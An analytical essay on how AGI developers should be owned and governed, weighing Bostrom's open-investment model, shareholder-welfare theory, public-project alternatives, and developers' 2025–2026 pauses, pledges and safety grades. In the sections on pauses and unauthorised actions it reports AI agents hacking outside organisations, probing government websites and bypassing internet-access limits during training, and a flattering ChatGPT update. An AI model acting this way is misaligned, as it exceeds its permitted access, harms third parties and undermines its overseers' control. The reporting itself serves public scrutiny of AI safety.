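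Some foreign public money is already in the industry. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan took part in a $13 billion funding round that Anthropic announced in September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). But Singapore and Canada were not racing the United States to AGI, so their investments do not test Bostrom's idea.

Google offers a closer test. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the time of the listing, and that this reduced by the same amount the further financing Anthropic could request from it. Google has kept developing competing models. Its stake in Anthropic is small compared with the value of its own business, so even in theory the stake should have only a modest effect.

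### Shareholders who want more than money

Bostrom expects AGI to affect shareholders' lives so deeply that they will care about more than its profits. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) explains how such concerns could change what a company does.

The economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and leave ethics to individuals and governments. This works for charity, because a company can pay a dividend that its shareholders can then donate. It fails when individuals cannot undo the harm a company causes. For example, a shareholder who gets an extra $100 because a developer released a dangerous model cannot use the money to recall it.

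In Hart and Zingales' model, each shareholder gives harm to outsiders a weight, λ, between 0 (no concern) and 1 (as much concern as for profit). She votes for the less harmful policy if

λ > extra profit from the harmful policy / harm it causes

Suppose releasing a model now instead of in six months would add $10 billion to profit and cause $40 billion of expected harm. Shareholders with a λ above 0.25 would vote to wait, and the delay would win if they held more than half the votes.

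Some evidence suggests that savers would accept lower returns. Rob Bauer, Tobias Ruof and Paul Smeets (2021) studied a Dutch pension fund that let its members vote on whether it should press companies harder on social and environmental goals. About two-thirds voted yes, including many who expected this to reduce their pensions. The vote had real consequences, which makes it better evidence than an ordinary survey, though AI safety may be harder for savers to judge than these goals.

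Takeovers can defeat the same shareholders' wishes. Suppose a careful company is worth $100 million and would be worth $150 million if it were careless. A buyer who cares only about money offers $120 million. Each small shareholder knows that her decision will hardly affect the outcome, so even one who would have voted against carelessness sells. A well-meaning buyer who tried the reverse would lose money, because she would have to pay $150 million for a careless company that would be worth $100 million once she reformed it. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift", a phrase that the Harvard Law Review later applied to OpenAI. They add that American takeover defences have made this kind of bid much rarer.

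Fund managers can cause drift too. Institutions held about 60% of American listed shares when Hart and Zingales wrote, compared with 16% in Friedman's day, and many managers believe they must vote for whatever earns the most money. Hart and Zingales propose that managers ask their savers how to vote, or offer funds that promise to vote a certain way.

If a rival will release a similar model anyway, waiting might prevent only $5 billion of the $40 billion harm. A shareholder who considered only consequences would then vote to release the model, however much she cared about outsiders. Hart and Zingales raise this dilemma but leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do in your place.

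### How many votes did the public get?

Members of the public can buy shares in Anthropic and SpaceX, but they cannot outvote the founders, however much they care about people outside the company. Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold the public 1.13 billion shares, which carry between 7% and 8% of the votes.

SpaceX gives public investors one vote per share and insiders ten. Reuters' *SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk to retain control via supervoting shares* (2026) describes other provisions that could limit shareholders' influence on board elections and force their legal claims into arbitration.

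Bostrom's proposal does not rule out one person controlling the company. He wants votes and profits to be widely spread, but his example of different share classes gives some shares one vote and others 1,000. A founder who held 1% of the company in shares with 1,000 votes each would control about 91% of the votes if all other shares had one vote each.

Founder control protects a company from the hostile bids that Hart and Zingales describe, and they mention it as one way for a well-meaning founder to keep a company careful. It works only while the founders remain well-meaning. At Anthropic, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the founders' special share can lapse if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days and a further 450 days then pass. Ordinary shareholders would then decide general matters and elect the minority of directors whom the trust does not choose.

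Anthropic could learn what its shareholders want much sooner than that by holding a non-binding poll, for example on how much profit they would give up for more testing. This would cost very little and leave the founders' control intact.

### Objections to open investment

The computer scientist Wei Dai objects that open share ownership rewards people for making the world more dangerous. In a comment on Bostrom's paper, Dai describes turning down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation to avoid adding to the risk of human extinction. Ignoring dilution, $10,000 invested then would have been worth about $15 million at the listing. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating money that people invested under the existing rules. Governments could still tax very large gains more heavily, and moral praise or blame might be a better response to what investors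 did.

Dai's point about incentives applies more strongly to future investments than to past ones. A tax announced today could discourage people from funding the next reckless developer, while taking money from Anthropic's early investors would not change what they had already done. But heavier taxes would make it harder to reassure the investors Bostrom's model depends on.

Another commenter argued that profit can corrupt the people inside a company, as it did in the tobacco industry, and that those who run a company can use it for their own ends. Bostrom replied that officials and charity managers also abuse their positions, so critics need to show that companies are worse. He thought the comparison might depend mainly on who would be in charge. His reply is a reasonable answer to the complaint about self-serving leaders, but only a partial answer to the one about profit, because officials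 do not normally receive shares worth millions for cutting corners.

Critics also ask what would stop the most powerful project from taking over. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a speculative scenario in which the first project to build superintelligent AI could quickly disarm every other military power. Bostrom says that two parties can refuse to go ahead under his model, the company and its host government, whereas a state project has only one.

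But Bostrom also wants political leaders to own shares, so that they will resist expropriation. A senator with $5 million in AGI Corp has the same reason to oppose a costly safety rule as to oppose nationalisation. If enough officials hold shares, the government's veto will no longer be very independent of the company's. Public officials could keep their savings in funds that exclude AI developers, but this would remove some of the political protection Bostrom is counting on.

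In *Open Global Investment* (2025), Algon collects other objections, including that China and perhaps even the United States cannot credibly promise to respect foreign investors' property. Bostrom accepts that this makes the model less likely to be adopted, but not that it makes the model less desirable. He also concedes that anyone who wants to stop AGI development altogether should look for a different model.

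### Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat

Bostrom compares open investment with three kinds of public project. CERN is a European physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern together. Intelsat began in 1964 as a consortium of governments that built a worldwide satellite network.

| Model | Who would own and control it | Bostrom's main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project for AGI | One government | Excludes other countries, concentrates power, needs a lot of public money |
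| CERN for AGI | Member states jointly | Slow to set up, and hard to keep secure with staff from many countries |
| Intelsat for AGI | Member states, with votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use | Slow to negotiate, and has no private owners to defend it from seizure |

None of these would end the race by itself. The Soviet Union set up its own satellite network, Intersputnik, to compete with Intelsat, and Bostrom's AGI Corp would probably face rivals too.

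Supporters of a national project think companies are unfit to develop advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect its models from Chinese spies, and that superintelligence would be safer under a constitutional chain of command than under a chief executive. But a state project would not necessarily be cautious. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win the race to AGI.

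Money is less of an obstacle for America than Bostrom suggests. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost about $40 billion a year at its late-2026 rate, or roughly 0.6% of US federal spending. CERN's members would find that much spending harder, since CERN's entire annual budget would cover about two weeks of it.

Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue for Intelsat as a model. They expect people to use AGI mainly for commerce, so they think a satellite business is a better guide than a bomb project or a physics laboratory. Intelsat also started faster than Bostrom's objection implies. The founding countries signed interim agreements in August 1964, and the first satellite was in orbit by the following April. They left the permanent agreements for later, and these took effect in 1973. The American member had 61% of the investment in 1964, and the United States accepted a smaller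 share as other countries joined. But the United States led satellite technology by a wide margin in 1964 and could set the terms, whereas China now has capable AI developers of its own.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) propose an international consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with member states banning everyone else from doing so. This would remove the pressure to keep up with competitors, which no form of share ownership can do alone, but it would require the major powers to trust one another far more than they do now. Bostrom points out that if they did, they might equally agree to leave the work to a single company they all partly owned.

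Government projects have so far been more modest. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model trained on public computers. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), enough to be useful for research but far from the frontier. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion plan for large computing centres and called it a "CERN for AI", though it is a partnership with companies. In November 2025 Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which will use the American national laboratories' computers and data to build AI for science. His order compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic soon signed up as partners.

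These projects show that governments can train models and pay for computers. They are much weaker evidence of whether a government would hold back a frontier model it badly wanted. In Algon's own comparison, the three public models rate slightly higher than open investment for enforcing safety standards inside the project, and today's companies rate lowest. That is one writer's judgement, and the public models' rating probably depends on the government having an inspector who can say no to it.

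## What AI developers have done when caution was costly

In 2025 and 2026, several AI developers stopped training, held back models or postponed a stock-market listing, citing safety. In the same period they weakened safety promises and released models that critics thought were rushed. All of them were companies, although a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Their records can help compare ordinary companies with public benefit corporations (PBCs), but they don't show how cooperatives or state projects would behave.

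### Pauses and delays

| Date | Decision | Likely cost | Who announced it | Known part of the corporate form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI delays a free, downloadable model for more safety tests | Small | Sam Altman | None |
| February–June 2026 | Anthropic holds back Mythos | Part of its lead over rivals | Anthropic | The trust's agreement with the founders may have helped |
| August 2026 | OpenAI stops some training for two weeks and delays its largest run | Weeks of progress | OpenAI | None |
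| August 2026 | Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments for several weeks | Slower training | Anthropic | None |
| September 2026 | Meta confirms that it delayed a Muse model | Later release, little lost revenue | Mark Zuckerberg | None |
| September 2026 | OpenAI rules out a listing in 2026 | Small | Sam Altman | None |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a new flagship model | OpenAI | Its safety committee could have acted, but nobody has said whether it did |
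| November 2026 | Anthropic delays the next model's initial training by at least six weeks | Part of its lead over rivals | Dario Amodei | None |

OpenAI paused some training in August, weeks after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to its post *Path to Astra*, the company stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. On September 20, another agent bypassed limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

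OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over safety concerns. According to KTVU, its own researchers had raised them. Many of these researchers presumably hold OpenAI equity, so this is evidence against the fear that staff with shares will always press for speed.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when it was arguably behind. Karpf (2026) wrote that month in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and beating OpenAI. A developer gives up more by holding back its next model when it is behind than when it has a comfortable lead, so this decision is the best example in favour of today's companies. But OpenAI has a nonprofit parent whose committee can halt a release. If the committee took part in the decision, an ordinary company might not have done the same.

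Postponing its listing cost OpenAI much less. Estrada (2026) reports in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that Altman said on September 11 that this would be an ill-advised moment to go public "given everything happening with safety". OpenAI had filed confidentially in June for a possible offering. It still raised money privately in November, and it may have had commercial reasons to wait, since press reports in December said it had missed revenue targets. Altman's reasoning also conflicts with Amodei's claim that a listing makes caution easier, and each man's opinion suited his company's plans.

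Anthropic's August pause came after it admitted that its models had hacked three organisations. In a post on August 31, it said it had also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It has not published an estimate of the cost. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22.

Anthropic probably gave up more by holding back Mythos. In October Amodei wrote that the delay had likely used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But the US government imposed some of the restrictions on the model, barring Anthropic from releasing it to foreigners from June 12 to June 30, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

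The November delay moved the start of initial training for Anthropic's next model to January 2027. Small-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, the delay could use up nearly half its lead.

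Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. But Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so it had new products to sell during the pause.

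Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic had disclosed the training delay in its registration document on October 26. This makes the rise in its share price on November 30 even weaker evidence that investors approve of caution, because they had known about the delay for a month and the price may already have reflected the cost.

Meta is the only ordinary company in the table. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed Muse over safety and security concerns, and implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. So a developer can delay a model without being a PBC or having a trust. But Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a late model costs it much less than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic.

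### Weakened promises

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' dangers. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

This sequence fits what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which a careful company leads its competitors to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can reward caution as well as speed.

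Several companies later weakened their promises. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. At the time, its nonprofit was in control and investors' returns were still capped. Anthropic's new policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

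By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Two of these developers are public benefit corporations and two are part of ordinary companies, so industry-wide pressures probably mattered more than corporate form. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

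Anthropic's change can reasonably be defended on the grounds that a developer that stops alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. But a promise to pause only with a significant lead applies when a developer has the least to lose by pausing. If every developer adopted the same condition, at most one could be far enough ahead to have to pause, and in a close race none would be.

Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the board had to approve this change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's directors did not become a majority of the board until April, so they could not have blocked the change by themselves. The public does not know whether the trustees objected.

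### Rushed releases and unauthorised actions

Several releases in 2025 drew criticism for haste. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check its newest models, when it had once allowed months. Later that month OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good. It began withdrawing the update three days later and admitted its mistake.

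Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British legislators later accused the company of breaking an international promise. xAI released Grok 4 that July without any safety report, a day after the existing version of Grok posted antisemitic messages. More testing would have delayed each product by weeks in a crowded market. The companies' managers appear to have made these decisions, and no public account describes a role for their boards or corporate forms.

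In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took unauthorised actions against other organisations during testing. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status did not prevent this. The companies disclosed the incidents differently. OpenAI had less choice than the others about disclosure, because Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion by its AI. Anthropic found its own cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs and reported them nine days after OpenAI's announcement, according to KTVU's timeline. Meta reported a case in early August and blamed a misconfiguration during testing by an outside company. Google waited about four months to disclose, until The Wall Street Journal asked.

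Anthropic handled disclosure better than Google, and its wider duties as a public benefit corporation might be part of the reason. A company that markets itself on safety also has a commercial reason to report its own failures before a journalist does.

### An independent scorecard

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the index doesn't cover the summer's incidents or the pauses that followed.

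The table combines the Future of Life Institute's grades with each developer's organisational form at that date. A score of 4.0 is an A, and 2.0 is a C.

| Developer | Form on June 3, 2026 | Overall grade | Score | Previous grade | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
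| Google DeepMind | Division of a listed company | C | 2.01 | C | C− | D |
| Meta | Listed company | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | Listed Chinese company | D− | 0.88 | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Division of a listed Chinese company | D− | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, then unlisted | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company | F | 0.47 | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Private French company | F | 0.33 | New | F | F |

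The two PBCs came first and second. If the order were random, this would happen one time in 36. But the two companies have a lot in common besides their form. Both began in San Francisco with a stated mission of safe AI, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Shared beliefs could have led them both to choose unusual structures and to spend more on safety.

Differences between developers of the same form are also much larger than the gap between the two forms. Google DeepMind scored only 0.27 points below OpenAI but 0.69 above Meta, although Google and Meta are both ordinary listed companies whose founders control the votes. OpenAI's grade is lower because its score fell slightly short of the 2.30 that would have kept it at C+.

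Changes in grades over time are also weak evidence about the effect of organisational form. xAI fell from D to F after it joined SpaceX, but DeepSeek fell just as far without a merger, and Meta improved without changing its form.

The index partly measures openness. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and the four lowest-ranked developers did not answer the survey, according to NDTV. These developers may do more for safety than outsiders can see, although a developer with good practices would have some reason to describe them. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit how it develops models. The index also grades governance, so a developer can gain marks for its structure even if that structure does not change its behaviour.

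Regulation also complicates the comparison. The reviewers thought that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' leadership on safety. Mistral, a French company, came last even though the European Union is a leader in AI regulation. Because the comparison covers nine developers in at least three legal systems, and only the companies can confirm many of the facts, nobody can reliably separate the effects of organisational form from those of founders, markets and law.

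The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a slowdown since 2023 and may judge companies more harshly than a neutral body would. Any such harshness would lower the grades overall more than it would change how the companies rank. Even Anthropic got only a D+ for existential safety, which covers its preparations for AI that could escape human control.

### Did the pauses show good governance?

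Most of the pauses followed an accident. OpenAI stopped training after the Hugging Face attack and again after the agent's escape in September. Anthropic paused its riskier environments after finding its own incidents, and Zuckerberg spoke of Meta's delay about six weeks after Meta had disclosed an incident. Such a pause may show that a company responds to danger, but it may also show that the company wants to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity. If a company continued unchanged after a known failure, the next victim could prove negligence much more easily.

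A pause is much better evidence that a developer is well governed if it comes before a public accident rather than after one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose half of all developers are well governed. If 90% of the well-governed ones and 70% of the others would pause after an accident, seeing a developer pause raises the chance that it is well governed only from 50% to 56%. If 40% of the well-governed ones and 5% of the others would pause before any accident, seeing a pause raises that chance to 89%.

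The restriction on Mythos is more persuasive than most of the later pauses because it came before the summer's accidents. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested might be too, if the committee acted before anything had gone wrong. The November delay is harder to judge. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted it, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had already named the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons to slow down. He urged every developer to behave as if the attack had happened to it. Learning from a rival's accident is a sign of good management, even if the company would not have slowed down without the accident.

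Political scrutiny was growing too. Johnson notes that the November announcement came less than a month after midterm elections in which many voters had turned against AI, and that House Democrats had called regulating it a top priority. The September essay came days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

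Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's warnings tend to appear close to its product launches and fundraising, though it admits that it cannot prove anyone timed them. The pattern is weak evidence of deliberate timing, because Anthropic launches something nearly every month and almost any essay it publishes will appear close to a launch.

thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, offers a more balanced judgement. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost in the short term and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its hand. He also thinks the Race to the Top a poor bargain, since Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for capability as well as for safety, and the standard at the top is still far too low. Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that leading gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also speeds up the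 field.

### Amodei's pledges

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed to only one, which was to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The other two, limits agreed among developers in democratic countries and coordination with governments such as China's, depend on others.

Anthropic has at least begun to keep its promise. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. On November 5 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of help from AI. The finding was awkward for a company that had just called for a slowdown and was about to go public. But Tech Trenches says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders still had to take much of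 the report on trust.

On the day of the listing, Amodei made a much broader promise. He said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times. Using driving as a comparison, he told CNBC that AI now made it possible to go 200 miles an hour instead of 60, and that Anthropic might choose to go 90.

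Taken literally, that would be 50% faster than before. METR's best estimate was 100% faster, but its range ran from 30% to 200% faster, according to Tech Trenches, so the measurement is too uncertain to show that he was wrong. Repeating the measurement in a year could show whether Anthropic had slowed down.

The six-week delay alone offsets little of the acceleration. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would produce the same progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. The delay could still be useful if it gives Anthropic time to fix specific weaknesses. According to Mynavi News, Amodei says the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

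Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make its successors more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Two weeks gives researchers some time to study a new model, but they may struggle to find rare faults.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot see when training starts or which research uses the new model. The embedded evaluators could check both. Letting them publish the dates would make Anthropic's promise far more credible and would burden the company very little.

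Amodei says that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves, and Anthropic has lobbied Congress on how to regulate them. In October Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted there. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Amodei's November essay proposed broader powers for regulators and more freedom for states. It is not yet clear which version Anthropic will support when Congress has a bill to vote on.

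On November 30, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the statement sets no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement, so a developer could probably sign it without changing its behaviour.

Karpf argues that the AI industry should not police itself at all, because the race for customers and investors rewards the wrong behaviour. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

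Anthropic may face something like that test in early 2027. In January, shortly before it publishes its first results as a listed company, it must decide whether its security is good enough to begin training. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied. An extension that let a rival overtake Anthropic, or that followed disappointing sales, would be much stronger evidence of his resolve than anything the company did in 2026.
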